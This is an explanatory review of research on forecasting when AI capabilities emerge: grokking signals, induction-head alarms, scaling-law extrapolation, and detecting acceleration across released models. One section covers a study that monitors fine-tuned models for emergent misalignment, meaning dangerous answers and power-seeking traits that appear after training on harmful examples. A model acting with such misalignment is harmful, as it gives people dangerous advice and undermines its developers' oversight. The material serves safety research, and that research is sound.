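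*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures the lead time of a signal based on the order of training updates. Two updates can produce different networks depending on which comes first, and Xu calls the size of the difference the commutator defect. It reflects how curved the error surface is around the network. The defect rose well before the network generalised on both tasks tested, simple commands (SCAN) and matching brackets (Dyck). When the time to grokking doubled, the lead slightly more than doubled, growing about 2.3-fold on SCAN (11 runs) and 2.2-fold on Dyck (14 runs). Amplifying the effect of update order also made grokking come sooner, by about 32% on SCAN and 50% on Dyck, so the defect seems to be part of the process.

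*Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), a companion paper, reports that the defect also grows in runs that never generalise. Growth in the defect can show that the network is reorganising, but an operator cannot tell from it whether the ability will follow.

### A forecast for each run

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint that Gunner Levi Howe posted in July 2026, measures both lead time and false alarms. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds. In this language, each token helps to predict the next, and stretches of text also repeat, so copying from earlier text gives a model an advantage. Howe varied the distance between repeats because an early design with a fixed distance had allowed models to copy by position, without needing an induction head.

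The event occurs when copying improves the model's predictions by at least 2 nats (about 7.4 times as much probability on the right token) in two tests in a row. The alarm goes off when any attention head in the first layer reaches a score of 0.10 for how strongly it attends to the previous token. The forecast is that the event will come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

These runs produced the rank correlation of 0.977 and the median lead of 975 steps. The loss alarm was equally well correlated, but its median lead was 50 steps. Howe found that early, gradual gains in copying did not predict the jump's timing (rank correlation −0.03). So in this set-up, a tester who watched only the model's answers would have had little warning until the jump was close.

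The forecast's value depends on how well someone could have guessed without it. All 30 events fell between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Aoyama and Wilcox's (2025) equation predicts when induction heads form from the training settings and the statistics of the text, but the settings were identical, so it predicts the same timing for every run. A single interval covering all 30 events would have to be 1,750 steps wide, while Howe's intervals are 300 steps wide. That improvement is useful, but the timing varied only modestly between runs. The slowest run took 1.31 times as long as the fastest, and the plan's minimum was 1.3.

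Howe then froze the rule and tried it on new runs. The first blind trial used a wider network and less repetitive text. All 10 events fell inside their intervals, and the pass mark was seven. The second used a new artificial language, and 9 of 10 events fell inside, as expected for 90% intervals. The median lead was 1,012 steps in the first trial and 988 in the second. Neither trial produced a false alarm, but each had only three runs without an event, so the results are compatible with an actual false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

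To see whether the order of events holds in models trained by other people, Howe examined checkpoints from Pythia and from two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models. In one OLMo model, the previous-token head had formed by 8 billion training tokens, when copying was still below the threshold. Copying had passed the threshold by 12 billion. In a second-generation model, the head was present at 1 billion tokens with no sign of copying, and the first checkpoint to show the ability was at 21 billion. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely these gaps can be measured. Public models cannot be used to test the forecasts themselves. Pythia, for example, has only one run per configuration, and all five models Howe examined acquired the ability at about the same point, around 2.1 billion tokens.

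### Runs in which the ability could not form

To measure false alarms, Howe built 15 training runs in which the model could not learn to copy. Ten used the same language with every repetition removed, so induction heads would not have helped the model predict the data. The other five used a model with a single layer, which cannot form induction heads. None of the 15 runs set off the alarm.

Howe had predicted that the previous-token head would form even in the runs without repetition and cause false alarms, but its score never rose above 0.061. A model can handle such a simple language by looking only at the current token, so it did not need the previous one. The absence of false alarms therefore showed little about how the alarm would behave in a language where the head is useful even without repetition.

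The next experiment used such a language, called the "trap" language, in which the next token depends on both the current token and the one before it. A previous-token head therefore improves predictions even if nothing repeats. Howe trained 10 models on a version in which copying could not develop, and the alarm went off in all 10, between steps 650 and 4,400. The head had reliably preceded copying in another language, but here it was an ordinary part of how the model predicted the next token.

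A combined alarm did better. It goes off only when the head's score and the early gains in copying pass their thresholds in the same test. It gave no false alarms on the 10 blocked runs. On 10 runs in which the ability did form, the order of the alarms matched the order in which the ability appeared, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early gains in copying were also unreliable alone, because they triggered too soon in two of these 10 runs. Howe had fixed the combination before seeing the results, although two earlier attempts to build a trap language had failed.

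This is the preprint's best evidence on false alarms, but the test was fairly easy. A model trained on data without repetition is unlikely to improve at copying, so half of the combined alarm would probably not go off in any blocked run. A harder test would use a model that starts to copy and then stops improving.

Something similar appears in the other half of the preprint, which covers 466 grokking runs. One set of arithmetic networks included runs that had built the relevant internal structure but could not generalise. No forecasting method kept its false-alarm rate to 5% or less on this set. The networks that could not generalise showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their transitions.

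### When the training changes

A forecast that the event would come a fixed 975 steps after the alarm passed both blind trials, so Howe looked for changes that would make it fail. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long. Halving the batch size, the number of examples per update, made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed forecast had passed because neither trial changed the pace of learning much.

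What stayed roughly constant was a proportion. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the way to the event, with a range of 74% to 90%. The event therefore comes at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Howe found this pattern after the fact, then froze an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step and tried it at a new learning rate. All five events fell inside. The two rules can give very different forecasts:

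| Step of the alarm | Interval from the fixed rule | Interval from the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2,750 | 3,575 to 3,875 | 3,050 to 3,740 |
| 5,500 | 6,325 to 6,625 | 6,105 to 7,480 |
| 11,000 | 11,825 to 12,125 | 12,210 to 14,960 |

The proportional rule applies more widely but is less precise. In the middle row, which is typical of the original runs, its interval is 1,375 steps wide, not much narrower than the 1,750-step interval that would cover every run without using an alarm. The five new runs fell well inside the rule's interval, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, so a tighter interval might work. But five successes in five are compatible with true coverage of only 55%, and Howe has no tested explanation for why the proportion should hold.

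Monitors for grokking failed more badly when the training changed. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, a monitor that combined several signals gave a median of 10,400 steps of notice (60% of the delay before generalisation) and no false alarms on the blocked runs. Howe then tested it on runs in which the experimenter held the overall size of the weights at an unusual level, and it failed. It had kept false alarms low by relying on features such as weight size, which the new training disturbed. An alarm based on weight size alone gave a median of zero steps of notice.

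A simpler probe of what the network had learned still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning under the same change, but it was prone to false alarms on runs that resembled real progress. The best compromise combined the probe with limits on weight size, which Howe took from earlier experiments on the mechanism instead of fitting them to the new data. This combination still gave 12,400 steps of warning and missed no events. Thresholds fitted to one type of network, arithmetic or digit, did not work on the other.

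The preprint's most impressive lead time turned out to be an error. A spectral probe that needed no labelled answers gave 34,200 steps of notice in an initial validation. In a registered follow-up, it raised false alarms on new negative runs, and closer analysis showed that it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's changes to the training. Hennick and Corlouer use different indicators, so this result does not refute their work.

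Howe uses these failures to set a minimum standard for any claim of early warning. A study must define the event by an absolute criterion, report ranking skill together with lead time, cap false alarms and include enough negative runs to enforce the cap, and score the frozen rule once, on new runs. The negative runs should also include traps, in which the suspected precursor forms for another reason. The traps are the most valuable requirement, because without them Howe would have published the simple alarm with a perfect record.

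The preprint is better evidence for the standard than for the method. Howe is its only author, it has not been peer reviewed, and the only record of its registered plans is in Howe's own repository. All the forecasts for language models concern one ability in two-layer networks trained on artificial text. The whole project ran on a single consumer graphics card, though this makes the experiments easy for others to repeat.

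### A good detector with no lead time

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect a change in behaviour rather than a new capability, using much larger models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. If those examples contain harmful medical advice, for instance, the model may also begin to give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Testing for it means generating and grading many answers each time, so an internal signal that takes less work to measure would be useful.

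The team chose seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. For each, they gave the original model instructions that expressed the trait and instructions that contradicted it, and used the average difference in its internal activity to define a direction. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model every 10 steps and measured how far its average activity had moved in each direction. A statistical model, fitted on earlier runs, turned the seven measurements into a predicted share of misaligned answers. The alarm went off if the prediction exceeded 6%.

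The monitor worked very well as a detector. On saved copies from 36 new runs, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous copies and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. It also passed a demanding test with safe copies that resembled dangerous ones, for which the team fine-tuned four models on harmless or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In two of the models, harmless training moved the internal state at least about two-thirds as far as dangerous training did, but the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.9% of safe copies across all four.

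The monitor added almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the crossing in 4, at the same test in 16 and after it in 4. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 steps, with tests every 10 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor as a low-resource screen to help developers decide when to run the full behavioural test.

How they trained and scored the monitor helps explain the result. They fitted it to the model's misalignment at the time of each test, so even a perfect monitor would change its output only when behaviour changed. They also counted an alarm before the crossing as an error, because that copy was still safe. All five of the wrongly flagged copies came from runs that later became dangerous, and at least four of them must be the early alarms. A team that wanted advance warning could instead train a monitor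 to predict misalignment 20 or 50 steps later, though the model's internal state may not hold that information. Howe's alarm comes early because it tracks a component that the ability needs, whereas the seven trait directions seem to track the change itself.

The monitor is also less reliable when the training method or the model changes. The 36 runs adjusted only a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning all the weights moved the internal state as far in 10 steps as it had previously moved in about 60, and the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous copies. On a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family, a monitor calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous copy. Recalibrating it on the new model's own runs reduced the share missed to 16%. Recalibration did not make the monitor reliable for models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began.

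### Why frontier developers cannot copy the method

Howe's original experiment needed 45 complete training runs, 30 to learn how the alarm relates to the event and 15 to check for false alarms. A developer that trains a frontier model once has no comparable set of runs, so it cannot tell how much the timing varies between them. The developer could calibrate the alarm on small models, but the forecast would then depend on calibration transferring from one setting to another, which failed repeatedly in these experiments.

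Even with unlimited computing power, the developer would have to know what to watch. Howe could choose the previous-token head because Olsson and colleagues had already explained how induction works. Nobody has a comparable account of the parts a model must form before it can, for example, find and exploit a new software flaw. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis of a one-layer network required a lot of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks on that one task. An ability that draws on many circuits may have several precursors, or none that always comes first.

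Another obstacle is obtaining negative cases, which are runs where the ability never develops. Howe suggests that developers could create them at any scale by removing the data an ability depends on or by restricting the architecture, and considers a library of such runs the work's most practical contribution. For copying, this meant deleting repetition from the data. A broad skill such as programming over many hours probably draws on so much of the data that removing the relevant parts would produce a very different model. The absence of a warning sign in that model would be weak evidence about the original. A developer might start with narrower abilities, such as using one particular tool, because both the blocked runs and the event are easier to define.

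The warning might also come late. If an ability appeared on day 60 of a training run and the warning came 84% of the way to that point, the developer would have a little over nine days. That is enough time to pause the run or prepare a closer test, but probably not to build new safeguards. Howe measured the 84% figure only in two-layer models.

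## Forecasts from smaller and weaker models

A developer that can afford only one frontier training run can still train many small models first and extrapolate from their results. But on many hard tests, every model below a certain size scores at chance. Suppose models with 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all get 25% on a test with four options per question. The line through these scores is flat, and it would look the same whether the ability appears at 16 billion parameters, at 16 trillion or never.

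Forecasting is much easier once scores have begun to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's abilities from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but that those smaller models already scored above chance. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that some abilities remained unpredictable.

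### Counting rare successes

A score of zero may only mean that the testers stopped too early. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, testers who make 20 attempts will miss the ability 98% of the time (0.999 to the power 20). With 3,000 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 5%.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, built a method called PassUntil on this idea. The model keeps answering the same question until it has succeeded once or twice, or has made about 100,000 attempts. Its score on that question is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts.

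To extrapolate, the team assumed that the model's error on each token of the right answer shrinks as a power of model size. The chance of a whole answer is the product of the chances of its tokens, so a model with *N* parameters should succeed at a rate of about

exp(−*c* / *N*^α)

where *c* and α are constants fitted to the small models. In this made-up example, the first two rows are measurements and the formula supplies the rest:

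| Parameters | Success rate | Expected right answers on 100 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 300 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 3 billion | 1.6% | 1.6 |
| 30 billion | 8% | 8 |
| 300 billion | 22% | 22 |

An ordinary test would almost certainly give the two smallest models a score of zero, although one is 100 times better than the other.

The researchers trained two series of models on different data, fitted the curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and forecast the results at 2.4 billion. They tried one curve for a whole test and a separate curve for each question, also using the model's loss on the right answers when successes were too rare.

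| Task | Actual score | Forecast, one curve per test | Forecast, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Guessing films from emoji | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights an error of 0.05%, which is the best of the four results. On the emoji task, which researchers often cite as an example of emergence, the question-by-question forecast was 19% too high. These are still good forecasts of scores that a normal test could barely measure. But the target model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and took about 2.6 times as much compute to train.

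The stopping rule also introduces a bias. If the true success rate is 1 in 1,000 and testers stop at the first success, the average of many such estimates is about 7 in 1,000, because a few lucky early successes raise it. Stopping at the second success reduces the average to about 2 in 1,000. Using a large, fixed number of attempts avoids the problem but takes more testing.

Some tasks did not follow the formula. On five of eight tasks that require a model to pick up an unusual pattern from examples, performance accelerated as models grew, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues prove that a chain of reasoning steps cannot explain the acceleration if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits performance on the whole chain. They suggest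 that a model may contain several circuits for the same task and that a faster-improving one takes over. This explanation fits the curves, but they did not use it to predict any. If it is right, results from small models may reveal little about the circuit that drives performance in larger ones.

PassUntil also requires a task on which guessing almost never works. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which would hide a real success rate of 1 in 1,000. Making 3,000 attempts takes little compute when the task is to write a short program that a computer can check, but a great deal when it is an agent task that takes hours.

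Testing a model repeatedly averages out the luck in its answers, but not the luck in how it was trained. Baherwani and colleagues found that the random seed can decide whether a small model gains an ability, so a forecaster with only one model per size could mistake an unlucky seed for evidence that models of that size can't gain it.

### Fine-tuning weak models

Snell and colleagues got information from models that score at chance even on multiple-choice tests by fine-tuning them on the task and observing how much sooner they improved. They used OpenLLaMA, an open family of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including copies saved during training. They tested the models on MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

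With only a few examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter copies scored at or near chance on all four tasks, while the larger models rose above chance before the end of their training. Fine-tuning raised weaker copies above chance too, and with more fine-tuning data, the rise began at even weaker copies.

The team measured a model's strength by its pre-training loss. They described accuracy as flat until the loss falls to a point *E*, then rising in a straight line. Their "emergence law" states how *E* depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

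*E*(*D*) = *k* (log *D*)^α + *C*

They fitted the constants by fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter copies on different amounts of data. They then extended the curve down to the few examples used in a prompt to predict the loss at which an ordinary prompted model would start to improve.

The team counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point, and all four did. To find out how early the method worked, they removed the strongest copies from the fit step by step. The last column converts the results into time, assuming for illustration that developers' training compute grows fourfold a year:

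| Test | Compute at emergence, relative to the strongest model in the fit | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

These are the earliest successful forecasts. On GSM8K, a later forecast that used somewhat stronger copies failed, and one after that succeeded. A forecaster who did not already know the answer could not have told which forecast to trust.

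The researchers also tried a harder case, the programming benchmark APPS, with Meta's Llama 2 models. The largest, at 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They forecast that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but could not check this because they had no larger model trained on the same data. The distance from 70 to 325 billion parameters was about 0.15 nats, so a margin of 0.1 nats can cover a large difference in model size.

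Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning makes an ability form faster or brings out one the model already has. The difference matters for safety, because in the second case anyone with suitable training data could already use the ability in the weak model. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which must combine many skills, and that the law may not transfer to models with a different architecture or training method.

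Larger models were already known to succeed on all four tests. The results therefore show how accurately the law can predict when a capability will emerge, but not how often it would forecast an emergence that never happens.

### Fits across many public models

Hundreds of trained models are available to download, but their makers used different data and methods, so models trained with the same amount of compute differ in ability. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore uses models' scores on simple benchmarks in place of compute. Across 77 models from 21 families, three combinations of benchmark scores captured about 97% of the variation in scores. The first roughly corresponds to general ability, and the others emphasise reasoning and programming.

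Call these combinations *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃. The method predicts a model's accuracy *y* on a harder task from

log(*y* / (1 − *y*)) ≈ β₁*S*₁ + β₂*S*₂ + β₃*S*₃ + α

which gives an S-shaped curve. Within a family, the combinations rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

The team fitted the curve on 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 stronger ones. The curve predicted performance well on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Forecasts from compute alone were much worse. For the two arithmetic tasks, too many models below the compute limit were already near perfect, so the researchers cut the limit to a quarter. The lower limit made the test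 harder, but they chose it after seeing the scores.

The method also predicted the gains from chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues had found to help only large models. On two collections of agent tasks, it accurately predicted GPT-4's score from much weaker models. The agent results are weak evidence because the held-out set, the top tenth of a short list of models, contained only GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on one collection and only GPT-4 on the other.

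The study's strongest part is its registered forecast. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and tested them in September on 20 newer models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts on the four emergent tasks were accurate.

However, the formula needs the new model's scores on simple benchmarks, so a tester can use it only after the model has been trained and run on them. The tester can then estimate what else the model can probably do. To warn of a model that does not exist yet, a forecaster would first have to predict its benchmark scores, which adds another source of error. The weaker models used to fit the formula also need to score at least slightly above chance on the harder task. The study did not cover fine-tuning or methods that use much more compute on each answer, and such methods soon became central to reasoning models.

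In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead use pre-training compute to estimate how high a score developers can reach after fine-tuning and other later training. Using thousands of open models, they fitted an S-shaped boundary that 98% of models should fall below. They used models from one period, usually three months long, to fit the boundary and models from the next period to check it.

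On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. Even a 2-point error can mean that twice as many models beat the boundary as intended. The S-curve had an average error of 2.2 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat boundary that ignored compute. These checks covered only amounts of compute already present in the earlier period, so they tested whether the boundary lasts over time but not whether it extends to larger models.

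Mathematics was the main exception. In a separate fit that included release dates, the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based only on size would have missed almost all the improvement in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new training recipe would show up as too many models above the old boundary, but a tester could see this only after those models existed.

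### How often tasks follow a simple curve

These successes came from a limited choice of tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that only 18 (39%) improved along the expected curve as pre-training loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend.

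The pattern could also depend on details that seem minor. On a test of conversational questions, models trained on the text collection RedPajama improved sooner than models trained on C4 when the researchers measured loss on web text, but later when they measured it on program code. They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found clearly different patterns on three of the tasks. Performance on CommonsenseQA, for example, followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer options and differed in other ways.

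The 39% figure counts S-shaped jumps as irregular, although Ruan and colleagues predicted some jumps of that shape, so it is not the share of tasks that can be forecast. It also comes from one set of models, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problem. But their result is a good reason to distrust a method that has succeeded on four hand-picked tasks, because someone who starts with a new task does not know whether it is one of the irregular ones.

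Careless training of the small models may be part of the trouble. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 4 to 268 million parameters. With only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, the team found no usable scaling law for pre-training loss. With 256 combinations, the law was accurate and extrapolated over about one order of magnitude, but small errors grew quickly beyond that. Trying more settings therefore makes forecasts of loss more trustworthy, though the team still considers forecasts of individual tasks unreliable.

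A more direct reply is to drop simple formulas. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a neural network on 144 training runs, each scored on 66 tasks, to forecast the accuracy of other models. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-curve, even though the researchers gave the S-curve the true future loss. The network also worked on unfamiliar model families and on 13 randomly chosen tasks left out of its training. Its 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results.

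This is strong evidence that the usual formulas waste information. But the network forecasts the later part of a run from its beginning, so it cannot predict how a large model will perform before training starts. It could also miss a rare jump and still have a low average error if most tasks change slowly.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another method, rBridge, which uses a frontier model's written reasoning to decide which of a small model's errors matter most for a task. This could help a developer that is catching up to the frontier, but it is less useful for warning of an ability that no model has yet, because there may be no correct reasoning to use.

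### What a fair back-test needs

To show that a method can warn of a jump, researchers have to fix the forecast before anyone measures the larger model. They also have to choose the tasks before they know which ones jumped, and include tasks that never jump, since these are the negative cases. None of the forecasting studies meets all three conditions:

| Study | Forecast fixed before measurement | Tasks chosen without regard to jumps | False alarms measured on tasks that never jump |
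|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (repeated attempts) | Yes, by their own account | Partly | No |
| Snell and colleagues (fine-tuning) | No, the larger models were already public | No | No |
| Ruan and colleagues (simple benchmarks) | Yes, for 20 later models | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues (compute boundary) | No, but they kept later models out of the fit | Yes, a leaderboard's standard set | No |
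| Hu and colleagues (neural network) | No, but they kept the test runs out of training | Yes, including 13 random unseen tasks | No |

The 46 tasks that Lourie, Hu and Cho sorted would be a useful starting point, because performance on many of them never improves cleanly. The results are public, so the tasks couldn't be used for a blind test with the same models, but they could show whether a method forecasts a jump on every flat curve.

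A blind test could start with 40 tasks on which every available model scores at chance. Forecasters would set a pass mark and publish a list of the tasks they expect the next model to pass. Suppose one method flags 12 tasks, and the model passes 8 of the 40, including 6 of those flagged. The method caught 75% of the jumps, half of its alarms were right, and its false-alarm rate was 19% (6 of the 32 tasks that stayed flat). A study of only the 8 tasks that jumped could have measured the 75% but not the other two figures.

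## Detecting a change of pace across released models

A change of pace only shows up over several releases, and most benchmarks saturate before there are enough of them to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI trends, avoids this problem by joining many benchmarks into one long series.

### One scale for many benchmarks

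The method gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope α. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where σ is an S-shaped curve, the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A steep slope means that the benchmark goes from too hard to too easy over a small range of capability. Take an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3. GPT-4 in its March 2023 version, which has an estimated capability of 1.60, would score 23%. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (1.97) would score 48%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2.65) would score 88%.

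A program searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the published scores. The data contain 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. If two models were never tested on the same benchmark, the fit compares them through other models that were tested on the benchmarks of both. The researchers therefore dropped models with three or fewer scores. The scores determine only relative positions, so the researchers set the scale's zero point and unit by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

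The fit does not use release dates or training compute. When the researchers plotted the results by date, the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Reducing each model to one number leaves out its strengths and weaknesses on particular benchmarks. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images.

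The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so older models' scores can shift slightly even when nobody has retested them.

### The detector and its false alarms

To look for a change of pace, the team keeps only the models that were the best when they were released. A program then fits a line with one bend to their capabilities over time, estimating the date of the bend and the two slopes. If the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

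The researchers tested the detector by giving it only the benchmark scores from artificial histories. In these histories, capability rose steadily and then sped up on a known date, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old pace. One example covered ten years and had 600 models and 30 benchmarks, with each model scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks.

With moderate noise, the detector found a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and the detector found a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold or an eightfold one.

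The 38% false-alarm rate is an average over histories with no acceleration. The rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. The paper gives no further breakdown, so a user can't tell which conditions keep the rate near 14%.

The two results are related, because a detector that often goes off when nothing has changed will sometimes go off by chance soon after a real change, which a simulation counts as a fast detection. This might partly explain why the size of the acceleration mattered so little.

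The paper acknowledges the problem, calls the method ad hoc, and recommends it as a monitoring tool that flags possible accelerations for further investigation. Epoch AI's popular summary says that the simulations "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months" and that the method could give early warning, but it does not mention the false alarms, which would outnumber the correct ones if breaks were rare.

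The alarm also comes after the pace has changed, so it can only warn of the consequences. Suppose a dangerous ability is a year away at the old pace. If the pace doubles, the ability is six months away, and an alarm three months after the change gives three months' warning.

Doubling the pace also makes little difference within three months. If the old trend was 0.55 units a year, doubling it adds about 0.14 units beyond what that trend would have produced. That is the estimated difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, so one unusually good release can look like a change of pace.

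### The bend in 2024

On real data, the detector put the bend in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units per year before that and 0.689 after, a ratio of 1.95. The threshold for an alarm was 2, so the detector didn't raise one. When the researchers added the sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the bend moved to mid-2024.

A threshold of exactly 2 is a poor choice for detecting a doubling. If the measured ratio is equally likely to be too high or too low, any one check has a 50% chance of missing a true doubling.

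Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, but fitted the bent line to only the 17 that set a new record. In the best fit, the line bends on 8 April 2024. It rises 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it, a ratio of 1.85.

To test this result, the analysts resampled the data 2,000 times. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra parameters. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for some acceleration is therefore fairly good, but its size and date are much less certain.

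The date also makes the cause harder to identify. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. But the first reasoning models in its table, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, after the interval for the bend had ended. Reasoning models could still be the cause, because if scores jump suddenly, a continuous line has to steepen before the jump to reach the later points.

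### Whether anyone could have noticed at the time

The models released in late 2024 and 2025 are what put the bend in April 2024. Someone working in April 2024 did not have them. The scores in Epoch AI's table allow a rough check of how the record would have looked:

| Date | Best model so far | Its score | Gain over the previous 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.3 | 1.5 |
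| End of June 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 132.3 | 6.5 |
| End of September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.4 | 10.6 |
| End of December 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
| End of June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.8 | 16.4 |
| End of December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 11.7 |

In the week of the fitted bend, progress appeared to have almost stopped. The 12-month gain reached about twice the earlier slope only in December, eight months later. A 12-month measure reacts slowly by design. A shorter one would have risen sooner but would have depended on fewer models.

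Even in December 2024, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the rise in 2024 was making up for a slow 2023. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to o1 in December 2024, the best score rose by an average of 8.6 points a year, almost exactly the slope that the later fit gives for the slow period.

The detector's real record at the time would have been worse than this table shows, because the scores come from a fit made later. More than half of the benchmarks listed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* came out after April 2024, and many of these are the hard tests that now separate the stronger models from one another. A fair back-test would refit the index for each month using only the benchmarks and results that existed then, run the detector, and count the alarms. Epoch AI does not report such a test. The paper's back-test, which extrapolated from just before the first reasoning models,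 tested a forecast of the trend rather than the detector.

Anthropic has come closest. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which describes the model's pre-release tests, it applied a version of the same slope ratio to its own models. The analysis used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. To check whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears, the team refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then. This is the right kind of test, but the system card gives no numerical result for it.

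For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three preceding models is taken as the bend. A range this wide is unsurprising because the line after the bend covers at most three model-to-model steps. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, and Anthropic names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but concluded that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of progress. It interviewed the people involved, who traced the gains to human research, though it said it could not publish the details. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because experiments also need computing power. It also noted that any help from Mythos Preview would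 show up only in later models. A slope ratio could not have settled any of this, because it measures only the pace of progress.

### Eight curves instead of one bend

Comparing only a straight line and a bent one leaves out smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a straight line, a line with a possible bend, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Another option is to draw separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

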